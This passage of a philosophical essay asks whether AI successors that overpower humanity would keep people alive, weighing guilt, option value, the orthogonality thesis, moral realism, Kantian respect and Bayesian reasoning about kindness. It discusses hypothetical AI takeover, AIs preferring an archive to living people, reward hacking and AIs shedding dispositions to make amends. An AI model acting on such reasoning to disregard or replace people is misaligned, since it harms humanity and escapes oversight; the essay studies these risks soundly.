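Guilt is the painful feeling of having wronged someone. People feel it when they believe they are responsible for a harm and broke a standard they accept. It differs from regret, which can concern a harmless mistake such as selling a house too early, and from shame, in which people think badly of themselves as a whole. Guilty people usually want to confess, apologize or make amends.

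The biologist Robert Trivers gave the usual evolutionary explanation of guilt in 1971. Humans depend on partners who return favors, and someone caught cheating may lose a partner worth far more than the gain from cheating. Guilt pushes the cheat to repair the damage and behave better afterward. In 1994 the psychologists Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton similarly argued that guilt mainly serves to strengthen close relationships, which fits the common experience of feeling guiltier about hurting a friend than about hurting a stranger.

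In experiments published by Ilona de Hooge and colleagues in 2011, people who felt guilty toward one person gave that person more when dividing up money, but they took much of it from an uninvolved third person and gave up little of their own. The results suggest that guilt can make people want to compensate their victim without making them more generous overall.

Guilt about extinction seems odd under Trivers's explanation, because an extinct bird cannot forgive anyone or return a favor. Like affection for a seal pup, this guilt is probably a side effect of a response that evolved for dealing with other people.

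### Does blame make people pay more?

Several experiments have tested whether people care more about environmental damage when humans caused it. In 2005 Erwin Bulte and colleagues reported a survey of Dutch people about protecting seals. The benefit to the seals was the same in each version, but the cause of the threat varied. People offered to pay more when the cause was human activity than when it was a natural virus.

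Someone who cared only about whether the seals survived would offer the same amount in both cases. The result therefore suggests that responsibility is a motive separate from existence value. But people who read about damage from an industry may be moved by anger at the industry, which economists often call the outrage effect, rather than by guilt. Arrow and colleagues had a similar worry, and wanted surveys to keep dislike of big business from inflating the answers.

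Mark Ferguson and Nyla Branscombe came closer to measuring guilt itself in a 2010 study of global warming. They told some American students that people were causing it and others that it was natural, and they varied how serious they said the effects would be. Students felt most guilty on behalf of their group when they read that people were to blame and that the effects would be minor. The guiltier students were more willing to save energy and pay green taxes. Guilt probably moves people most when they think they can still put things right, which may explain why the smaller harm produced more of it.

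If that is correct, guilt should motivate people more when a species is declining than when it is already extinct. But neither experiment dealt with extinction, and both measured what people said rather than what they gave up. They are fair evidence that blame matters but only weak evidence that guilt would sustain an expensive effort for decades.

### Leopold and the passenger pigeon

In 1947 bird lovers in Wisconsin dedicated a monument to the passenger pigeon, and Aldo Leopold wrote an address for it. American Heritage's *Tribute To A Feathered Tempest* reprints much of a later version. Leopold thought it "a new thing under the sun" for one species to mourn another. He imagined that the hunter who killed the last mammoth thought only of steaks, and that the sailor who clubbed the last great auk "thought of nothing at all", though the men on Eldey were in fact thinking of the merchant's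 money. Leopold wrote, "Had the funeral been ours, the pigeons would hardly have mourned us," and he took this difference as evidence of human superiority.

Bowdoin College's *Death of a species* quotes a passage from Leopold's original address in which he warned that people who sincerely grieve are tempted to believe they had no part in the killing. He said that the grandfathers who shot the pigeons "were our agents" because they shared the conviction, which his listeners had only begun to doubt, that more people and more comforts matter more than the beauty of the land.

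This guilt comes from belonging to the society that did the harm. Most of Leopold's listeners had never shot a passenger pigeon, but they lived on farms and in towns that had replaced its forests, and he asked them to accept responsibility for that exchange. He acknowledged that they were better housed, fed and clothed than their grandfathers, but thought people might be grieving because they were "not sure, in our hearts, that we have gained by the exchange". That sounds as much like regret as guilt, and it is unclear how much of the grief would have remained if people had been sure they had gained.

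The mourning also came too late for the pigeon, which had been extinct for 33 years. It could still help other birds, since people who feel guilty about one extinction may try harder to prevent the next. But an AI's guilt over human extinction would come too late to help any humans. To protect people, the prospect of guilt would have to deter the AI beforehand, as it does when someone keeps a promise because they know how they would feel if they broke it.

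### What an AI would need

To respond as Leopold did, an AI would have to recognize that its own actions had helped cause harm to people, accept a standard by which that harm was wrong, and have some reason of its own to repair the damage or avoid causing it. Current language models can already explain who is to blame in a story and write a moving apology, but neither ability requires them to accept the standard or to act on it when doing so conflicts with their other goals.

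An AI might not have to feel anything to act on a form of guilt. In 2017 Luis Moniz Pereira and colleagues simulated agents with a very simple version of it. Each agent counted its own betrayals of a partner and, once the count reached a threshold, made amends in a way that reduced its own payoff. When more successful strategies were allowed to spread, agents that made amends regardless of how their partner behaved soon lost out to agents with no guilt. Cooperation flourished only when agents made amends on the condition that a partner who had also cheated did the same.

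The simulation's results are consistent with Trivers's view that guilt is beneficial when it preserves a useful partnership. AI systems that still need people to run power stations and build computer chips might therefore benefit from something like guilt. AI successors would not need human partners, and competition among them could favor those that felt no guilt toward people. But the simulation does not cover guilt like Leopold's, which extended to the pigeon although he gained nothing from its goodwill. If developers gave AI systems a strong enough disposition to make amends to people, it could likewise outlast the conditions that first made it useful, unless the systems removed it from themselves.

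Leopold's guilt also depended on identifying with the hunters. An AI system might not think of an earlier model, or another company's model, as one of its own kind. It could then regret any harm those models did to humanity without blaming itself, much as people regret the extinction of the dinosaurs.

Humans would have made the AIs, whereas the pigeon did not make humans. Many people feel they owe something to their parents, and an AI that learned from human writing could pick up that attitude. But children develop it over years of depending on particular caregivers, with brains that evolved to form such bonds, and training bears little resemblance to that childhood. Being made by people could even weaken an AI's guilt, because guilt requires a sense of responsibility and the AI could fairly say that people had chosen its motives. It might also conclude that its makers had treated it badly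 and owed it amends.

Unlike the pigeon, people could also ask for a remedy and accept an apology, so they are much closer than any bird to the kind of victim guilt evolved to deal with.

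## Whether any rational agent would have reason to preserve species

Biophilia, guilt and the pleasure of giving are feelings that evolved in humans, and a mind with a different origin might have none of them. But mathematicians accept a valid proof whether or not they like the theorem, and AI successors without these feelings might likewise accept an argument for preserving species, if there were an equally good one. People have mainly argued either that a species may turn out to be useful or that destroying one is morally wrong. We need to consider these arguments separately, because an AI with no interest in morality could still find a species useful.

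### Keeping the option open

Anyone who destroys the last members of a species gives up any use it might later have had. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed how to include this loss in a decision. Economists call the worth of keeping something because it may prove useful later and its loss cannot be undone *option value* or, more technically, quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* lists three conditions for it: the benefits must be uncertain, the loss must be irreversible, and waiting must bring new information. Someone who will never learn more about a forest therefore gains nothing by putting off the decision to clear it.

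Suppose, with invented figures, that clearing a forest brings its owner 30 units of benefit now and 70 later, 100 in all. Leaving it standing brings 10 now, with a 30% chance that it contains something worth 200 later and a 70% chance that it is worth only 10. If the owner has to make a permanent choice now, preserving the forest is worth 10 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 10 = 77 on average, so the owner should clear it. But if the owner can first wait to find out what the forest contains, they can keep it if it is valuable and otherwise clear it and still collect the later 70. Waiting is worth 10 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 70 = 119 on average, so the owner should leave the forest alone for now, and the option value is 119 − 100 = 19.

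This calculation doesn't depend on human feelings. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) points out that the result holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk, and that the benefits need not be measured in money. An AI that wanted only paperclips could measure them in paperclips. Option value is therefore a good candidate for a convergent reason to keep rare things. However, it is only a reason to wait. In the example, there is a 70% chance that the owner clears the forest one period later anyway.

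The best-known real case is a perennial wild relative of corn that botanists found in 1977, high in the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco. Ordinary corn has to be replanted every year. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, noted that seed and preparation cost American farmers about $150 a hectare on some 28 million hectares, so a perennial crop could save them around $4 billion a year. Fisher and Hanemann later used partly hypothetical figures to analyze whether to preserve the plant's habitat. They put the expected future benefits at $0.76 billion from preserving the land and $3.11 billion from developing it, and the option value at $0.33 billion. On these figures, people should preserve the land for now unless developing it would bring at least $0.33 billion more in immediate benefits.

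A species chosen at random is worth far less than that as a source of discoveries, because another species may do the same job. *Biodiversity Prospecting*, an article by the economist David Simpson in the magazine *Resources*, values one more species at the expected payoff from testing it, multiplied by the chance that all the others fail. Suppose that a new drug is worth $1 billion, that researchers can test a million species for free, and that each species is equally likely to contain the drug. An extra species is then worth at most about $370, which is its value if that likelihood is one in a million. If the likelihood is ten times higher, the value falls to about 45 cents, because some other species almost certainly contains the drug. *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (Simpson, Sedjo and Reid, 1996) calculates an upper bound on the value of an extra species and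 finds it modest even under favorable assumptions. Simpson's article estimates that drug companies would pay only a couple of dollars a hectare to preserve land, even in some of the world's richest habitats.

Conservationists sometimes argue that we should save a species because we don't know what it might be good for. In his 1986 essay "Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism", the philosopher Elliott Sober replied that ignorance of a species' value is not evidence that it has any. He also argued that a small chance of a great benefit is not enough reason by itself, because people routinely accept small chances of great losses, for instance when they board a plane.

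### Living people or an archive

An AI would have more reason to preserve humans than to preserve a random beetle species. Humans are the only species known to have built a technological civilization, so an AI that wanted to understand such civilizations would have no other example to study. For this reason, some people expect superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, to investigate their own origins closely. An AI that spread through space might meet aliens or machines that aliens had built, and humans would be its best evidence about how a biological species comes to create AI. Even an AI that wanted only to collect gold atoms would have this reason to study humans, because hostile aliens could take its gold.

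Critics reply that an AI interested in human history wouldn't need living humans. It would have the records people left behind, and one more generation might provide any further data it needed. It could also simulate people, study other AIs, or breed new species and experiment on them, and it could repeat these studies, unlike human history. Defenders answer that it could take billions of years to learn everything about humans. That may be true, but the AI would still have to prefer studying humans to everything else it could investigate with the same resources.

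The AI's reason to keep living people therefore depends on how much they would add to whatever else it could keep. Suppose that keeping a living population uses 1 unit of resources and has a 5% chance of yielding information worth 40. The expected value is 0.05 × 40 = 2, twice the resources used, so an AI with no alternative should keep the population. Now suppose that the AI can make an archive of records, genomes and brain scans that uses only 0.01 units and captures 95% of that value, or 1.9.

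| What the AI keeps | Expected value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living population | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Archive | 1.9 | 0.01 | 1.89 |
| Both | 2 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Once the archive exists, keeping the living population adds only 0.1 in value and subtracts 1, so the AI does best by keeping only the archive. The people would be worth keeping only if the archive captured less than half of the value, or if the information were worth more than 400 instead of 40.

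An archive may not capture the assumed 95%. Fisher and Hanemann note that a single specimen of the wild corn would have been less likely to produce a successful hybrid than the whole preserved area. Archives also leave out whatever nobody thought to record. Biologists have extracted DNA from great auk remains, a use no Victorian collector could have planned for, but nobody can now watch a great auk colony raise its young. An AI that knew it might have overlooked something would have some reason to keep the originals. But an AI able to take over from humans would probably also be very good at recording and simulating them, and if it wanted some living people as a precaution, a small sample might be enough.

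Musk's point that keeping people around would take only a very small share of a powerful AI's resources doesn't change this. As long as the AI had another use for those resources, it would compare the 0.1 with what the same unit could yield in that use.

A useful species can also be treated terribly. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry and happens to rank humans among the most symmetrical things. They think it would breed or clone the most symmetrical people and store them using as few resources as possible. They compare this with chickens, which people keep in large numbers because nobody has found a more efficient way to produce eggs. Farmers have bred some chickens to grow breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Any pressure to treat the birds better comes from people who care about chickens as well as eggs.

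Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that humans would stay useful. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they point out that a human and a chess program playing as a team are now weaker than the program alone. They conclude that humans would be worth keeping for their usefulness only if they were the best way to satisfy one of the AI's preferences, and that for almost any preference they would not be. This is persuasive about uses the AI already knows of, but it doesn't rule out option value, which concerns uses the AI hasn't discovered yet. The possibility of an archive is a stronger objection to option value.

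### Intelligence and final goals

An AI might instead preserve species because it had worked out that destroying them was wrong. The main obstacle to this hope is what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. For example, a highly intelligent AI could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

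The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reasoning can only discover how ideas are related or what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the arithmetic would not move him without that desire. Nor does it concern us that one thing causes another if we don't care about either. Hume therefore called reason "the slave of the passions", meaning that it can direct desires but can't create them. On his view, even someone who would rather let the world end than put up with a scratched finger is not making an error of reasoning.

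Hume allowed that a desire can be unreasonable in a loose sense, if it depends on a false belief or if the person chooses a bad way to satisfy it. Most of the Icelandic fishermen who hunted the great auk seem to have thought there were more auks in Greenland. Correcting that mistake might have stopped a fisherman who wanted the species to survive. Columbus Delano, however, understood that the bison might disappear from the prairies. He had no such false belief to correct, so on Hume's view reasoning could have changed his mind only by appealing to something else he wanted.

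Many philosophers think Hume was wrong and that some beliefs can motivate people by themselves. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because an AI might become arbitrarily intelligent without forming such beliefs, or might form them but have stronger desires. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought that was irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it, but the man could still be a brilliant planner.

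The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that AI successors will probably have strange goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the scenario of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Bostrom's argument requires only that such an AI be possible. But the argument from conservation depends on what AI successors would probably want, so a strong tendency for intelligence and good values to develop together would support it even if there were exceptions.

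### Would an AI act on moral truths?

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares ethics with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove the same theorem correctly will get the same result. Sekatskaya thinks that if there are moral truths of the same kind, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree on them. She does not think this is certain, partly because recognizing an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfill it.

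A stronger argument, due to Olle Häggström and set out in Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, would close that gap. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that it is possible to know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism). On these premises, a superintelligence would discover what it ought to do and be motivated to do it.

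These views are respectable but far from universal. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned toward realism and 41% toward internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. In addition, many internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

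Dung grants the strongest form of internalism for the sake of argument but still rejects the conclusion. Strong internalists accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no pull to behave well, but they say that such a professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgments. They would have to say the same of an AI that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. "This is not comforting," Dung writes, because strong internalism restricts what we should call a moral judgment without limiting what an intelligent system might do.

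Dung also discusses a more modest reason for hope from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that a system might learn to respond to moral considerations as part of learning to respond to evidence in general. Railton cites psychopaths, who lack conscience and may also be worse at some kinds of learning. If he is right, developers would find it hard to build a highly intelligent system without moral abilities. Dung answers that being able to tell right from wrong is different from caring about it. An AI whose only final goal was making paperclips would usually make fewer of them if it changed that goal, so it would have no motive to change it.

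People sometimes revise their deepest goals after reflection, so it is fair to ask why an AI would not. Dung's answer relies partly on how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward that its developers specify, and it can become excellent at this for almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to go around in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If it could not, general competence would limit a system's goals somewhat, though these limits might have little to do with being good.

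### How far reasoning widens the circle

*The Expanding Circle* (1981), by the philosopher Peter Singer, gives the best-known account of how reasoning could make people more moral. It compares reason to an escalator that leads upward and out of sight. Early humans learned to count because it was useful. They had no idea that counting would lead to fractions, square roots and eventually calculus, but each step followed from the ones before.

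Singer thinks ethics began in a similar way. Early humans already had an inherited tendency to help relatives and return favors. Once they could talk, they could also ask one another for reasons. In his example, a woman says she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers. The others ask what makes her case different. "Because it benefits me" will not satisfy them, so she has to offer a reason they could accept too, such as that the best warriors deserve more. She is then committed to giving more to anyone who fights as well as she does. Singer argues that people who keep reasoning like this will find it arbitrary to count only their own tribe, then only their own race, then only their own species. They should end up giving equal weight to the similar interests of every being that can suffer or enjoy life.

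This gives some support to the idea that an AI could reason its way to concern for humans. But Singer's story begins with creatures that already care about one another and have to live together. The woman needs the other gatherers to accept her reasons, whereas AI successors would not need permission from humans. Sekatskaya's account of how moral norms evolve has a similar limit. She argues that, as long as cooperation remains mutually beneficial, any sufficiently intelligent social beings would probably adopt certain norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group, because groups without that rule tend to collapse. Such norms could make AIs treat one another well without protecting people.

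Sekatskaya also argues that an AI that already cares about humans might choose to keep that concern even if it could rewrite itself. She compares this to a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us from caring about babies. We would refuse to take it because we care about babies now. This seems right, and it would make an AI's concern for humans more durable, but the AI has to have that concern in the first place.

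In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) challenges the idea that there are moral truths for the escalator to reach. Evolution has strongly shaped what people value. Nearly everyone thinks parents should look after their children, and ancestors who felt no such concern would have left fewer descendants. Street asks moral realists how this history is related to the moral truths they believe in. If it is unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if human values had ended up correct. Street compares this with setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist can reply that our ancestors survived because they could perceive moral truths. But biologists can explain parental love without mentioning moral truths, so this reply adds nothing to the explanation.

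Realists can reply that people evolved the ability to count because it was useful too, and they still discovered truths about numbers. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued in 2012 that impartial concern for strangers is hard to explain by natural selection, so it more probably comes from reason. This is a serious answer, but mathematicians have much better ways of finding their mistakes than moral philosophers do. AI could in principle help, because if a mind with a completely separate origin reached the same moral conclusions as people, that would be evidence that both had found something real. Language models provide little evidence of this kind because they learned from human writing, so their conclusions aren't independent of ours, which is another case of Galton's problem.

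If Street is right, an AI with different starting values could reason perfectly and reach different conclusions from ours. It would not have made a mistake that a better argument could correct.

### The last man and the last of a species

Even if reason does lead to moral concern, the concern may not extend to species. Singer's principle covers individuals that can suffer. A species can't suffer, and a rare frog feels no more pain than a common one. Someone who wants to save red squirrels may favor killing gray ones, but a follower of Singer would give both kinds' interests equal weight and might well object. So an AI that followed Singer's reasoning all the way could become very kind to animals without acquiring the conservation ethic, much as Ashoka did.

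In 1973 another Australian philosopher, Richard Routley, proposed a thought experiment to show that ethics had to consider more than harm to people. The last man on Earth knows that nobody will come after him, and before he dies he painlessly destroys every living thing he can. He harms no other person, and nobody will miss what he has destroyed. Routley expected people to judge that the man had done something wrong, and argued that traditional Western ethics could not explain why.

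The example is useful because it rules out any future benefit to people. But the last man also kills many animals, and someone who cares only about individual animals can object to that. A better test of the conservation ethic would be a last man who burns the last patch of a species of moss, which has no feelings. Some people will still feel that this is worse than burning a common moss, though probably fewer will be sure. Others may be reacting to the man's character, since wanton destruction is ugly even when it does no harm.

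Routley's argument also works only on people who share his objection to what the last man does. He showed them that this objection conflicted with a theory they accepted, and invited them to change the theory. An AI without the objection would have no conflict to resolve. Its position might resemble the last man's, since it too could destroy other species without answering to anyone.

### Value with and without a valuer

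The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III defended the conservation ethic without relying on human reactions. In "Duties to Endangered Species" (1985), he argued that a plant has a good of its own even though it feels nothing, because it grows, repairs itself and resists death. He thought a species similarly maintains a form of life over millions of years, which its individual members pass on. Rolston called extinction a kind of "superkilling" because it ends the whole line and prevents every future member from existing, whereas killing one animal leaves others like it alive. He therefore defended shooting feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, to save endangered plants.

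If Rolston is right, any sufficiently perceptive mind could discover the value of a species, and the conservation ethic could be convergent. His view would help the argument from conservation most, but it is hard to defend. Natural selection does not aim at preserving species, and most species that ever lived are extinct. A species persists because individuals reproduce, and it is unclear why this gives the species interests of its own. Sober similarly objected that we can say a car needs oil just as we can say a plant needs water, yet nobody thinks we owe the car anything for its own sake. Rolston could answer that people designed the car for their own purposes while nobody designed the plant, but this difference doesn't explain why the plant's needs should matter morally. Hume's problem would also remain, because an AI could agree that a species maintains a form of life and not care whether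 the species continues to do so.

J. Baird Callicott, another American philosopher, thought that nothing could have value without someone to value it. He took from Hume the view that moral judgments express feelings, and from Darwin the view that these feelings evolved because groups whose members cared about one another and about the group did better than other groups. From Aldo Leopold he took the idea that soils, waters, plants and animals form a community to which people also belong. Once people learn this from ecology, Callicott argued, the feelings they already have for their communities should extend to the natural one.

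On this account people can still value a species for its own sake, just as parents value a child for the child's sake even though the parents do the valuing. Callicott also answered the charge that this makes ethics a matter of taste. He argued that evolution gave nearly all humans similar moral feelings, so people who know the same facts should tend to agree.

Callicott's answer works among humans because they have a common biology. An AI could know far more ecology than Leopold and accept that living things form a community, but without the inherited feelings for communities, it would have no reason to care about this one. So if Callicott's defense succeeds, the conservation ethic depends more on human nature, and the missing premise of the argument from conservation becomes harder to support. His account allows for an AI that acquires similar feelings from its training, but its concern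 would then come from the training rather than from reasoning.

Sober's own proposal has much the same consequence. He suggested that people value species somewhat as they value works of art. We care more about an original painting than a perfect copy, and we may care even more if it is the last by that artist. This explains better than a theory about interests why people mind losing the last members of a species more than losing the same number of common animals. But Sober didn't think this value had to exist independently of those who appreciate it. His proposal would make the ethic depend on a sense of beauty, or on something very much like existence value, that an AI might not share.

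Rolston argues for a kind of value that an AI could discover for itself, but his argument is the weakest of these. Callicott and Sober explain more plausibly why people care about species, and both of their explanations start from human responses. Someone may yet find a better argument for value that is independent of any valuer. Given the existing arguments, though, it would be unwise to expect an AI to reach the conservation ethic by reasoning alone.

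### What humans could claim as persons

Humans have a claim on AI successors that a beetle would not have, because humans can act for reasons, make plans, and give reasons for objecting to what others do to them. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that this capacity gives all rational beings, human or not, a special status, and that we must never treat them merely as means to our own ends.

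One modern version of the argument begins with the agent's own choices. When someone chooses a goal, they treat it as worth pursuing because they chose it, which means treating their ability to choose as important. Other people have the same ability. If it makes the first person's goals worth respecting, consistency requires that person to respect everyone else's. An AI that chose its own goals and reflected on them could come to respect humans by the same reasoning. Sekatskaya similarly suggests that an AI that values its own autonomy could see that others value theirs and respect it, though she expects the AI to want the same respect in return.

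This argument would protect people much better than the conservation ethic would. A conservationist can allow the deaths of many individual animals if the species survives. A Kantian AI could not kill most of humanity and keep a healthy breeding population, because it would owe respect to each person. It also could not replace people with happier beings, though an AI that only added up interests might consider that an improvement. The argument would not protect the beetle, which can't reflect on its goals. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals mainly because it makes people crueler to one another.

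The argument is far from certain to persuade an AI. A Humean would say that the AI could value its own choices simply because they are its own, and ignore everyone else's without being inconsistent. The AI might also decide that human reasoning was too crude to count. Kant's standard was whether a being can act for reasons at all, however clever it is, but an AI would not have to adopt it. Enslaved people could also argue their case, and most slave owners ignored them. An AI would not have the owners' financial interest or prejudices, and it might follow an argument more consistently than they did. But it might also lack the sympathy that helped turn some people against slavery.

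Human conservation of other species doesn't show whether this protection would work. People who set aside forest for chimpanzees don't do so because chimpanzees have reasoned with them, and they don't show the same respect for the leeches in the reserve. Evidence about whether powerful agents respect weaker ones who can reason with them has to come mainly from how humans have treated other humans.

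## Estimating from a single example

Humanity is the only known species that has decisive power over other species and uses some of it to protect them. The Victorians, the Tsleil-Waututh and the shoppers in Atlanta are all human, so for this purpose they count as one case. How much that case helps someone predict the behavior of another powerful species depends on how much they already thought such species vary.

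How much the human example reveals about other species depends on whether their values have a common cause. Suppose two people both think that, on average, 1% of powerful intelligent species would protect weaker ones. The first believes that some unknown law of psychology makes either all such species protective or none of them, and gives "all" a 1% chance. On learning that humans protect chimpanzees, this person should become certain that every powerful species would do something similar. The second believes that each species gets its values through its own accidents, with a 1% chance of turning out protective whatever the others are like. After learning the same fact about humans, this person should still give the next species a 1% chance.

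### Two priors with the same average

Most opinions fall between these extremes. Statisticians call the opinion someone holds before seeing the evidence a *prior*, and they often use a Beta distribution to describe a prior about a proportion. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of earlier cases with and without the trait, although they need not be whole numbers. The expected frequency of the trait is α/(α + β).

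*What if we find nothing?* (2025), a paper about searches for life on other planets, updates such a prior by the standard rule of adding 1 to α for each case with the trait and 1 to β for each case without it. If we count Earth as inhabited and Mars and Venus as uninhabited, we add 1 to α and 2 to β. Observing one protective species therefore changes the expected frequency to (α + 1)/(α + β + 1).

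Take two priors that both start at 1%:

- Beta(0.01, 0.99) starts at 0.01/1 = 1%. After one protective species it rises to 1.01/2 = 50.5%.
- Beta(1, 99) starts at 1/100 = 1%. After one protective species it rises to 2/101, or about 2%.

The sum α + β determines how far one case moves the estimate:

| Prior | Before | After one protective species |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.0001, 0.0099) | 1% | 99% |
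| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 50.5% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 10% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2% |
| Beta(10, 990) | 1% | 1.1% |

Someone with the Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior is extremely unsure how common the trait is. They give about an even chance that its frequency is below one in 10³⁰, which in practice means never, and a chance of about 0.7% that more than half of powerful species have it. Observing that humans have the trait rules out "never" and makes all frequencies from 0 to 100% about equally likely. The 50.5% therefore mostly reflects ignorance, rather than a finding that about half of powerful species are protective.

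Someone with the Beta(1, 99) prior is much more confident, and puts the chance that more than 10% of species have the trait at only about 1 in 34,000. This is roughly what a person might think after examining a hundred powerful species and finding one protective one. Nobody has done that, so someone with this prior needs a theory of how minds acquire their values that is good enough to replace the missing data.

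### Beakers, planets and minds

Astronomers have the same difficulty because they know of only one inhabited planet. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) describes an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which a chemist tests whether an unfamiliar compound dissolves in water. It should dissolve in nearly every beaker or in almost none, so one trial gives a fairly conclusive answer about the rest. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) applies similar reasoning to planets. Either very few suitable planets produce life or almost all do, because it would be odd if the laws of nature were tuned so that about half did.

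Jaynes's reasoning from one sample to the rest works well for compounds because every sample has the same chemistry. If concern for weaker beings follows from something all intelligent minds share, one protective species is similarly strong evidence about the others. But if it depends on each species' history, one protective species is weak evidence, just as one islander who plays the cello is weak evidence that the others do. The history of the conservation ethic, which includes egg collectors and a dispute over feathered hats, looks more like the second case, though people could have reached the same ethic by several routes.

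People can easily mistake a conclusion that comes from their prior for one that comes from the evidence. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis used life's early start on Earth to argue, with 95% confidence, that life has a more than 13% chance of arising on an Earth-like planet. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that they assumed in advance that every value of that chance was equally likely, which is overconfident for people who don't know its order of magnitude. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) agrees that this assumption largely determines their conclusion. Someone who infers from "humans protect chimpanzees" that "powerful minds usually protect weaker ones" may be making the same mistake.

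### Whether AI belongs in the class

Even a perfect estimate of how likely powerful species are to develop a conservation ethic would be of little use for predicting AI behavior if AI systems were too different to belong in the same category. Similarly, a chemist who has watched salt dissolve can predict what more salt will do, but has learned very little about sand.

Suppose someone with the Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior thinks there is a 20% chance that AI successors belong in the same class as humans, and a 1% chance that they have a protective motive if they don't. The estimate for AI is then 0.2 × 50.5% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.9%. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, it is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.2%. A low estimate can therefore come from a narrow prior, from doubt that AI belongs in the class, or from both.

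In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. They still think such care is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained to predict text and solve artificial problems. They compare the AI to a robot arm. Someone who had studied only biological arms might expect a robot arm to be soft and full of blood, but the reasons human arms are that way don't apply to an arm made of metal and powered by electricity.

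Soares makes a similar point in *niceness is unnatural*. If horses were the best vehicles anyone had seen, people might guess that all powerful vehicles taste good when cooked. The more someone learns about how vehicles work, the less likely this seems.

These comparisons show that a trait such as blood can be universal in one class and absent from the next, but they don't show which other traits are like this. Both kinds of arm have joints, because anything that reaches around corners has to bend. To decide whether kindness is more like blood or joints, we need to know what causes it.

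### A millionth and a trillionth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, argued for a large update in a 2023 exchange with Soares on the forum LessWrong. He defined *kindness* as the share of its resources an agent would devote to helping existing weak agents get what they want. A very small share could be enough, because he was asking only whether an AI would make a trivial effort to help a weak species.

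Christiano estimated that humans spend much more than a millionth of their resources this way. The world produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a millionth is about $100 million, and American animal charities alone spend more than that. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year. He said most human societies would spend far more on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

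As Christiano understood them, Yudkowsky and Soares thought there was about a 90% chance that an AI's kindness would be less than a trillionth. That seemed strangely confident to him. He asked what makes humans so weird, since they are the only intelligent species anyone has observed and are at least a million times kinder than that.

He gave two reasons to think that tiny amounts of kindness could be common. First, a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances for at least one of them to be kind. Second, there would be almost no selection against so small a preference. If two AIs repeatedly doubled their resources, but one gave away a millionth of what it had before each doubling, it would have only about 0.01% less than the other after 100 doublings. A process that removes waste would have much larger sources of waste to remove first.

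Soares doubted that humans are an example of kindness in this sense. He said that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into beings that understand friendship. He expected that people who met a young alien species would likewise want to improve it. If he is right, the one observed case shows a desire to improve other creatures instead of kindness, and it is unclear whether an AI with a similar desire would help people in ways they want. Christiano thought most people would try something different if they learned that a creature disliked their help.

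Soares summarized Christiano's argument as saying that, having seen humans care about other creatures, we might start with about a 50% chance that the next kind of mind will too. Arguments about human peculiarities might reduce this to 10%, but shouldn't reduce it to 0.1%. The 50% is close to the result from the Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior. Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat toward thinking there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that a random unfriendly AI would keep people around in an altered form.

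Christiano also answered the objection that kindness ought to be rare and that one case can't change that expectation much. He thought the belief that kindness is rare was a poorly grounded guess about the space of possible minds, and weaker evidence than the single observation. This seems a fair criticism of anyone who starts from Beta(1, 99) without explaining why. But priors on the other side have the same problem, because someone who doesn't know how widely minds vary shouldn't be confident that one case will move them to 50% either.

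### Accidents that add up or multiply

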